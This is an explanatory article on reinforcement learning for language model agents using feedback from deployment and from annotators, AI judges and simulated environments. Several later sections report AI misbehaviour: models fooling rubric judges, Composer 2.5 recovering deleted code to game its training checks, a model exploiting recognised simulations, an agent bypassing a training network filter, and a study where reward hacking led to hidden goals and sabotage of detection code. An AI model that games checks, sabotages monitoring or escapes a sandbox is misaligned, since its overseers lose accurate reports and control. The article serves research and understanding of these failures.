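# Training language model agents by reinforcement learning on feedback from inside and outside deployment

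## Feedback from inside and outside deployment, and how it trains a model

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps instead of answering once. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then adjust it in a phase called post-training. Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and an algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from paid annotators, another model, an automatic check, or the people who use the finished product. The algorithm can be the same for all these sources, but what the model learns may differ a good deal.

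In situ feedback arises while the deployed system is doing real work for real users, such as a rating, a follow-up message, a reverted edit, or the result of a tool call. Ex situ feedback comes from outside deployment, from paid annotators, AI judges, automatic checks, or simulated users and environments. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "in-situ" for the reactions of people in the middle of a conversation with a model, and contrasts these with labels from hired annotators and GPT-4. The matching term "ex situ" is used here for convenience, and the pair is not an established taxonomy. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use feedback in words and sorts them by when the feedback takes effect: when someone defines the task, while the agent works on it, or when training changes the weights. This distinction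 is useful because the same error message can redirect a single attempt or alter every later one. Sorting by source instead shows who pays for a signal and how much its giver could see.

### A passing test and a reverted patch

For example, a coding agent might be asked to repair a failing test. It reads the test and the function behind it, edits the function, runs the test suite and submits a patch. In a training environment, the patch might receive two pieces of ex situ feedback: the whole suite passes, and an annotator prefers the patch to a rival one. (Tayal and colleagues use nearly the same case, and observe that the test suite implicitly encodes a reward.) In deployment, the same patch goes to the developer who asked for it, who accepts it but reverts it an hour later. Her revert is in situ feedback that conflicts with the ex situ feedback.

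The two signals can differ without either being wrong. A test suite gives an exact result, but only for behaviour that somebody wrote a test for, so a patch can pass by handling the one failing input as a special case, or pass while breaking a module that has no tests. The annotator saw a few changed lines and a task description, without the rest of the codebase or the team's plans for it. The developer knows both, but her revert is only loose evidence of what she wanted, because it comes without a reason. The patch may have broken the login page, or a colleague may have already fixed the bug elsewhere. She may also have disliked the style, or wanted no changes that day because a release was due. The revert also arrives after the agent has moved on to other work.

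An early study with real users found almost no correlation between two such signals. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examined about 148,000 ratings, on a five-star scale, that eBay customers gave to machine translations of 69,412 product titles from English into Spanish. Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of those titles again. The correlation between the customers' average ratings and the annotators' was −0.05. Customers gave one listing for bean seeds an average of 1.0 star, and the annotators gave it 4.66. The annotators hardly agreed among themselves either (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), so the mismatch doesn't establish that they were right and the customers careless. Kreutzer and colleagues could not exclude that customers were rating the product,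 its picture or the whole purchase rather than the translation.

### Users first, then contractors

Users' clicks were already the standard signal for training models to predict responses to online advertisements, as Kreutzer and colleagues note. Researchers in machine translation then took up the idea, at first only in simulation. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2017 competition, organised by Amazon and Heidelberg University, in which a system translated one input per round and learned only from a numerical estimate of the translation's quality. A year later, the eBay researchers claimed the first real-world application to neural machine translation. The study's star ratings proved useless for training, since a model that learned from them scored exactly as well as one that learned from randomly shuffled ratings.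 Clicks worked better. When a customer typed a Spanish query and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words of that title that matched the query. The resulting model reached 34.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, against 28.4 for the starting model. Most of that gain came from exposure to translated product titles, since a model trained on all the logged titles, without using the clicks' match to the query, reached 34.4. The effect of the feedback is clearer in the share of query words that the translations preserved, which rose from 63% to 68%.

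The next system was a chatbot, described in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), that estimated from each reply whether its partner was satisfied. If so, it stored the human's reply as an example to imitate; if not, it asked "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. Periodic retraining on both kinds of example raised its accuracy at picking the right reply out of twenty from 30.3% to 39.7% when it had started with 20,000 ordinary training examples, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started with 131,000. Its partners were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally, and it learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The field then turned to paid judges. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), 40 contractors wrote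 model answers and ranked the outputs of GPT-3-based models. The rankings were used to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a labeler would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced in January 2022 that the new models were now the default on the company's programming interface. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

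### How a score changes the weights

A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in a given context. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines an agent's policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a distribution over the next action. In symbols this is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is everything the agent has in view at step $t$, $a_t$ is its next action, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. For the coding agent, $s_t$ holds the request, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run, and $a_t$ might be an edit or another command.

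A trajectory, $\tau$, is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, here from the request to the submitted patch. The reward $R(\tau)$ is a number that measures how good the attempt was. Outside deployment, it could be 1 if the test suite passes and 0 otherwise. Inside deployment, it could be 0 if the developer reverts the patch within a day and 1 otherwise. Someone has to choose that cutoff, and a patch reverted after it would count as a success.

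Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory as a product:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The factor $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the chance of the starting situation, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's choice at each of the $T$ steps, and the last factor is the world's response, such as what a test prints after an edit. Training tries to raise the expected reward over trajectories from this distribution. To see which way to move the weights, one differentiates. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The world's terms drop out:

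$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient. It makes learning from users possible because the training algorithm needs only sampled attempts and a score for each, not an equation for how a codebase or a developer will respond. The score can be based on whether the attempt was reverted.

Raw rewards make a noisy guide, though. With rewards of 0 and 1, every success pushes the agent's actions up by the same amount, however easy the task was, and a failure pushes nothing down directly. Practitioners therefore replace the reward with the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than was to be expected in that situation. The update becomes

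$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\eta$ is a small step size. In words: make each action more likely if things went better than expected, less likely if they went worse, and in proportion to the surprise. If the agent usually repairs such tests 70% of the time, a success has an advantage of 0.3 and a failure one of −0.7. Subtracting an expectation that depends only on the situation leaves the gradient the same on average and reduces its variance. Kreutzer and colleagues used a simple form of this on their logs, the current reward minus the running average of past ones, and found it especially helpful where the rewards were noisy. In the plainest version, all the actions in a trajectory share one advantage, so a pointless file search gets as much credit as the edit that fixed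 the bug.

Raising the reward is only half of the usual objective. The other half holds the model near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. Lambert points out that in standard training on human preferences, an episode is one prompt and one completion. For an agent, the reward covers a whole trajectory and the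 penalty adds up over its steps.

A larger coefficient $\beta$ penalizes the policy more for moving away from the reference model. For a single response, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model writes either of two patches with equal probability, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the rewarded patch 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.25$, it does so 98% of the time. A low $\beta$ makes sense when the reward is reliable.

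The divergence penalty is needed because the reward is often inaccurate. It stands in for something that nobody can measure directly, and an optimizer will find the cases where the two differ. In the eBay experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues combined their query-matching reward with ordinary imitation of logged translations, because the model would otherwise have learned to output only the query words. Imitation served the same purpose there as a divergence penalty. Ouyang and colleagues saw milder drift. Their models got worse on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until the researchers mixed updates on the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. None of these methods corrects a bad reward. If developers revert patches mostly over style, a penalty only limits how far the agent learns style instead of correctness.

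### Four questions about any piece of feedback

Descriptions of training methods tend to conflate where the feedback arose, who gave it, whether training was online, and whether the data were on-policy. These four properties vary independently, or nearly so.

Whether feedback is in situ or ex situ depends on the circumstances of the judgement, not on the kind of check or the origin of the prompt. The same test suite yields in situ feedback when it runs in a developer's repository during her working day and ex situ feedback when it runs in a training environment. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, through a trial interface, but contractors did the judging, so the feedback was ex situ. The crowdworkers who talked to Hancock's chatbot are a borderline case. They were conversing rather than annotating, but they had no purpose of their own in the conversation, so on a strict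 reading their feedback was also ex situ.

*PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025), a training environment in which language models play word games such as Taboo with each other, distinguishes "inside or 1st person" feedback, which comes from within the interaction, from "outside or 3rd person" feedback, which comes from a judge looking on. Whether the feedback comes from a participant or an onlooker is separate from whether it is in situ or ex situ. For example, a teammate who rejects the agent's patch in code review without having talked to the agent is an onlooker, even though the feedback comes from deployment. Feedback can also come from a participant outside deployment, such as a simulated customer who complains during a training exercise.

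Online training collects new outputs and feedback as it proceeds, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. Companies have good reasons to prefer offline training for live products. Kreutzer and colleagues mention the need to test an updated system before release and the risk of showing customers worse translations in the meantime. The drawback is that the feedback becomes outdated as the model changes. Hancock and colleagues compared a chatbot that gathered 40,000 corrections without retraining with one that they retrained after the first 20,000 and then used to collect the rest. The second did better by 0.4 percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference, presumably because its later corrections addressed mistakes it was still making. In Horst and colleagues' games, imitating recorded play improved a model on new rounds of familiar games but damaged other skills,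 while online reinforcement learning brought balanced gains without that damage. The two methods differed in algorithm as well as timing, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of fresh data.

Data are on-policy if the model version now in training produced them, and off-policy if an older or different model did. Offline data are usually off-policy, but a dataset sampled from the current model is on-policy until the first update. Online data can also be off-policy. For example, if the developer's revert arrives after the provider has shipped a new version, it is feedback on the old one. A dataset can also combine the two. Shi and colleagues used people's reactions to ChatGPT to train three smaller models from other families. For one version of the dataset, the smaller models wrote the responses themselves, so the outputs were on-policy when collected, although the complaints behind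 them were about ChatGPT's answers. Algorithms can partly correct for the difference between the model that produced the data and the model being trained.

Of the four combinations of source and timing, ex situ online feedback has recently become cheap to use for agents. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 3,300 environments, such as a simulated stockroom with hidden demand, for a few cents each. Before building each environment, they solved its underlying mathematical problem, so a fixed formula could score an agent's result on a scale from 0 (a default strategy) to 1 (the best possible strategy) without a human or AI judge. Training on three families of problems raised a model's mean score across five families from 0.204 to 0.815.

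| | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex situ feedback** | A model learns from ranked transcripts of finished word games (Horst and colleagues) | An agent acts in generated environments and a fixed formula scores each attempt (Shen and colleagues) |
| **In situ feedback** | A translation model learns from clicks that eBay logged under an older system (Kreutzer and colleagues); chat models learn from logged conversations with ChatGPT (Shi and colleagues) | A provider retrains its coding agent on this week's reverts, releases it, and collects next week's; the chatbot of Hancock and colleagues comes close, with crowdworkers in place of users |

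Logged user chats are in situ feedback used offline. The feedback comes from real users, but the model trained on the log never interacts with them, so the log can't show whether they would have preferred its answers. In situ feedback used online, the neighboring cell, would show this. But unlike actions in a simulated stockroom, every experimental patch would go to a developer with work to finish.

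## Feedback made outside deployment: annotators, AI judges and simulated environments

Agents fail constantly during training, but outside deployment their failures don't affect users. A provider can have a coding agent attempt the same bug fix fifty times, resetting the repository after each attempt and discarding every patch. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives cost, safety and privacy as the main reasons to train agents in simulation, and adds that nobody can reproduce a real situation exactly for a second attempt. The drawback is that the person who wanted the work done isn't there to judge it, so the judgement has to come from another source.

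### Paid annotators and the reward model

An annotator typically reads a prompt and ranks several candidate answers. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than contractors could read, so developers first fit a reward model, $r(x,y)$, to the comparisons and then use it to score each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

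The annotators never supplied scores, only choices, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives two patches rewards of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the first patch 73% of the time.

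Training compares such predictions with what annotators chose. If $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the first patch and 1.31 if she picks the second. Training on each comparison raises the chosen patch's reward and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient on each reward equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 if she picks the first patch and 0.73 if she picks the second. When annotators choose the first patch in 73 of every 100 comparisons, the increases and decreases cancel and the rewards stabilize.

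The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A reward model's score can therefore rank two answers to the same prompt but can't establish that either is good. The formula also gives each answer a single reward for all annotators. Suppose 73% of annotators always want a short explanation with a patch, and the other 27% always want a long one. The fitted rewards would be the same as if every annotator chose the short one 73% of the time. The reward doesn't reflect this disagreement, and training then pushes the agent towards the majority's preference.

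Annotators' preferences may also differ from users'. InstructGPT's contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, had to infer from each prompt what the customer had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues report that any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but this doesn't show whether customers would have agreed with them. The eBay study provides more direct evidence, since it found almost no correlation between customers' and annotators' ratings, though both sets of ratings were noisy.

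Even a perfect sample of annotators would leave a further problem, called over-optimization. The reward model has seen a limited number of comparisons, so it is wrong about some answers, and reinforcement learning steers the policy towards the answers that it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of people they used a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then trained language models to score highly on the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

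$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, chosen for illustration, it peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and is back at its starting level by 7.4. Larger reward models reached higher gold scores. A stronger divergence penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so in this experiment it worked much like stopping early. The gold judge was itself a model, so the experiment measured how reward models trained to imitate it diverge from it, but not how far either diverges from human judgment.

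### AI judges and written rubrics

Human annotators are slow, and few can assess technical work such as a database migration. A language model can compare answers instead, as GPT-4 did when labeling data for *WildFeedback*, or score an answer directly. Developers usually give such a judge written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, an earlier method that guided training with one fixed set of principles for every task. A rubric is more specific, listing criteria for a type of task or even a single prompt.

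In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) sets out, a rubric has $K$ criteria with weights $w_k$. The judge reads the prompt and the answer once and marks each criterion as met ($s_k = 1$) or unmet ($s_k = 0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

A rubric for the coding agent might give weight 5 to fixing the reported bug, 3 to leaving other behaviour unchanged and 2 to explaining the change. A patch that fixes the bug and explains the change, but alters other behaviour, scores 0.7. This score can serve directly as the reward in the policy gradient, without a separately trained reward model. A developer who dislikes the result can rewrite a criterion instead of hiring annotators again.

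The judge's errors go into the gradient too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

$$r_{\text{judge}}(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ is random and largely averages out over many attempts. The bias $B(y)$ doesn't average out, and it covers habits such as favouring long answers, flattery or answers that claim to be correct. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the expected bias while the expected true reward stays the same or falls. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does little harm, because training subtracts the expected reward, which removes the excess. Biases that favour some answers over others are more harmful, because the policy can learn to write the favoured answers.

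*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He et al., 2026) reports that models produced long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the judge. The coding agent could do this by ending its message with an assurance that it had checked every other module. If the judge believes this and marks the second criterion as met, the reward rises from 0.7 to 1.0 without any change to the code. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes policies that satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers drops. Over-optimization therefore still occurs when written criteria replace learned reward models.

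Detecting when a policy is exploiting its training judge requires a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* tests the current policy every 20 training steps on tasks from outside the training set, and both the training judge and a stronger model from another family grade the answers. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, a constant difference in strictness can't be the reason. To counter the exploitation, the method drops a random part of the rubric at every training step so that the target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* intervenes earlier, repairing defects in the rubric before training starts. In both cases the final judge may still be a model, and a stronger model can miss the same errors as a weaker one.

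### Environments that execute the work

A judge that only reads a patch can miss problems that running it would reveal. Developers therefore build executable environments for agents. Li and colleagues formally define an environment by its possible states, the actions available to the agent, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward. In a coding environment, the state is everything on a virtual machine's disk and in its memory, most of which the agent never sees.

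An attempt begins when the system copies a saved repository into a fresh machine. The agent issues commands, and the machine executes them and returns the output, until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. A program then inspects the final state, for example by running tests that the agent never saw, and returns the reward. Some environments replace the machine with a neural network that predicts what the machine would have displayed. The network is more flexible, but it can get the consequences of an action wrong.

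Li and colleagues assess environments on correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real setting, and note that only correctness has well-established assessment methods. But an automatic check can work as its designers intended and still produce results that differ from users' judgments. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests. The benchmark's check passes an attempt only if the final database matches the expected one. Participants called 70.6% of the failed attempts successful and 33% of the passed attempts unsuccessful or only partly successful.

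Those people were working from a script and couldn't inspect the database, so an agent that announced a refund without issuing it might have satisfied them. Other researchers have also found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. So the figures don't establish that the customers were right and the check wrong, but an agent trained on this check alone would learn something rather different from how to satisfy customers.

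### Composer 2 and a copy of the product

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail how a model was trained in an environment built to closely resemble deployment. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and in March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model meant only for that agent. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from Moonshot, trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning.

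The model trained in the same harness that serves Cursor's customers. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its prompt, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. Cursor ran a second copy of its production backend so that tools such as code search would behave in training as they do in the product. Each attempt had its own virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser. Cursor made a few deliberate exceptions: it checked the arguments of tool calls more strictly, to encourage precision, and sometimes took tools away. All internet traffic passed through a proxy that enforced rules on requests. (Sandboxed training can still reach outside systems: in September 2026 OpenAI paused tool-using training, evaluation and inference for its most capable models after an agent in a training run slipped past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot,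 as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.)

The mix of tasks follows the most common uses of the product, many of which popular coding benchmarks leave out. Developers mostly want the agent to change files, but they also have it answer questions, write plans, fix version-control problems and monitor long-running jobs. Cursor ran several attempts at each problem and updated the weights according to how the attempts' rewards compared. It never trained on the same prompt twice. Later in training it favoured harder problems, which it identified by how many turns and how much reasoning the attempts took.

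Cursor rewarded correct code that was also succinct and followed good engineering practice, but it doesn't give a full formula for the reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran the model during training, mentioned both AI judges and checks such as whether the code compiles. Cursor also rewarded good coding style and communication, and penalized bad habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It occasionally added one of these incentives to counter a behavior it saw emerge during training. Emerging behaviors included leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments and, at times, abandoning every tool but the terminal.

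One penalty has an explicit form. Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones, so it charged for effort at a falling rate:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The quantity $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses, and $k$ and $q$ set the curvature of the penalty. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first 3 units of effort carry a penalty of 2 points, the next 5 add another 2, and the 7 after that add 2 more. An unnecessary file search is therefore penalized more in a two-minute fix than in a two-hour refactoring. According to Cursor, the model learned from this penalty to make several tool calls in parallel.

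The results, all from tests that Cursor ran itself, look as follows (in percent):

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting point) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Its requests are vaguer than those in public benchmarks, with a median of 390 characters, and its reference solutions are larger, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%. The gain over Kimi K2.5 is largest on CursorBench, the test that most resembles the training environment. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain nearly disappears if Kimi's score is taken to be the 73.0% that Moonshot reported instead of the 65.1% that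 Cursor measured in its own harness. Some of the improvement may therefore be skill with Cursor's tools, which is what the company wanted. The table also doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the extra pretraining that preceded it.

As an agent improves during training, fewer problems remain useful, because if it solves a problem on every attempt, the advantage is zero and the weights don't change. Cursor ran into this with Composer 2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and selected or created harder ones as training went on. In one method, feature deletion, an agent receives a working codebase with many tests and removes a particular feature while keeping the rest functional. The new task is to restore the feature, and the existing tests for it provide the reward.

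Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, with each model running in its maker's harness. Cursor changed several parts of the training at once, so the score doesn't measure how much the synthetic tasks contributed.

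### Simulated users

Cursor could copy the developer's computer because a virtual machine with the same operating system and test program responds like the original. It had no equivalent copy of the developer, whose goal is partly unstated and may change when she sees the first patch. Another developer would also have reacted differently. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that modelling the user is the hardest part of reproducing Cursor's production environment. This is one of their reasons for also training on live use.

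The policy gradient can be computed without a formula for how a simulated user responds, but errors in the responses still matter because they affect the attempts over which training averages. If the simulated user responds differently from real users, the gradient is correct for the simulation rather than for deployment.

Most simulated users are language models instructed to play a person with a certain goal. They supply the user's side of the conversation and sometimes a rating afterwards. Zhou and colleagues tested the realism of 31 simulators by comparing them with people on the same tasks, using the same agent throughout. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its messages, its ratings and the agent's success rate matched the results with people. The best simulator scored 76.0, whereas groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0%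 of its messages, against 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, against 29.0% for people. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might write only that she needed help with a return. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people and with up to 77.8% of the simulated customers.

In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to avoid the faults they had found. Some features became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Realism may also depend on whom the simulator imitates. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that Seshadri and colleagues found simulators matched some demographic and dialect groups better than others.

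A simulated user's resemblance to real users matters for training only if it produces a better agent. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small chat model against different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the two AI judges that scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10. The judges knew the simulated user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out from the messages. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Then 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

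Training against the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator as its partner from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point version of the judges' scale. But people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time. Its advantage on a separate benchmark was greatest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where a correct answer depends less on understanding the user.

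Larger role-playing models produced no significant further improvement, but larger fine-tuned simulators did. This suggests that simulators are limited more by a lack of data from real users than by model capability. It also makes the distinction between feedback from inside and outside deployment less clear, because the best simulator in the experiment was trained on messages that people had written while using a deployed product.

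These results seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' ranking, in which four models specialised for user simulation or human-like conversation did worse than most of the general-purpose ones. One of them, UserLM-8B, had been trained on real users' messages and sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflict. A τ-bench customer must stick to a detailed script about particular orders and flights, and small specialised models are bad at following scripts. Sounding like a person matters more in open conversation, where there is little script to follow. Neither study trained a tool-using agent against simulated users and then tested it on real ones, so the value of a better simulator for coding agents is still unknown.

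### Exploiting the check

The feature-deletion tasks for Composer 2.5 depended on the deleted code being unrecoverable. In one case the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface. The restored features may well have worked, and in a real repository this kind of searching could even be welcome. But it made for bad training, because the model was rewarded for finding remnants instead of writing the feature. Cursor discovered the shortcuts with monitoring tools that use agents to look through attempts. The reward did not reveal them, and Jackson and colleagues regard this as the typical weakness of simulated training, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

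Some exploits depend on the agent recognising that it is in a simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in the Sequoia interview that the model can sometimes do this, and that it then tries tricks that earn more reward in the simulated environment. He gave no figures, and an interview is weak evidence. If he is right, simulations need to be realistic both to teach relevant skills and to keep the agent from recognising them. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a simulation will get test results that don't predict its behaviour in deployment.

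*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025), examines what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. One trick was to end the test program early with the code that signals success, so that no tests ran. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do badly on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide harmful ones. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in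 12% of attempts.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but much of its misbehaviour in agentic tasks remained. The researchers had more success when they added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that cheating teaches a model something general about acting badly only when it goes against the model's instructions.

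The researchers made cheating likely by choosing exploitable environments and supplying the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't measure how often production training goes wrong in this way. It does show that a faulty test suite can do more harm than was obvious before, when the obvious harm was an agent that writes patches that pass the tests but don't work. The changed prompt doesn't prevent such patches, so somebody still has to find the loophole and close it.

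## Finding feedback in what real users do and say

If an agent passes a test suite by cheating, the developer who asked for the feature will probably notice that it doesn't work. Her reaction is feedback that the training environment couldn't supply, but she rarely gives it as a score. She may complain, delete the code, rephrase her request or close the editor, and the provider has to infer from her behaviour how well the agent did.

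### Signals and their other explanations

Apart from tool results, which mainly help to locate the action that went wrong, most in situ signals fall into five groups.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How often it occurs | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the user liked an answer | Usually on 5% of answers or fewer | Mood, or a view of the whole product |
| Complaint or thanks | What was wrong or right | Complaints are common, thanks rare | A change of plan; politeness |
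| Accepted or reverted edit | Whether the work was worth keeping | On almost every change to a file | Nobody checked the work; the project changed course |
| Repeated request | That the first answer missed the point | Fairly common | The first request was unclear |
| Continued use or departure | Whether the product is worth the trouble | For every user, but late and without detail | Habit; a finished task |

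Ratings are direct feedback on an answer, but few users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. Search engines learn from clicks instead, but people seldom click on links in a chatbot's answer, and it is unclear what a click implies about the answer.

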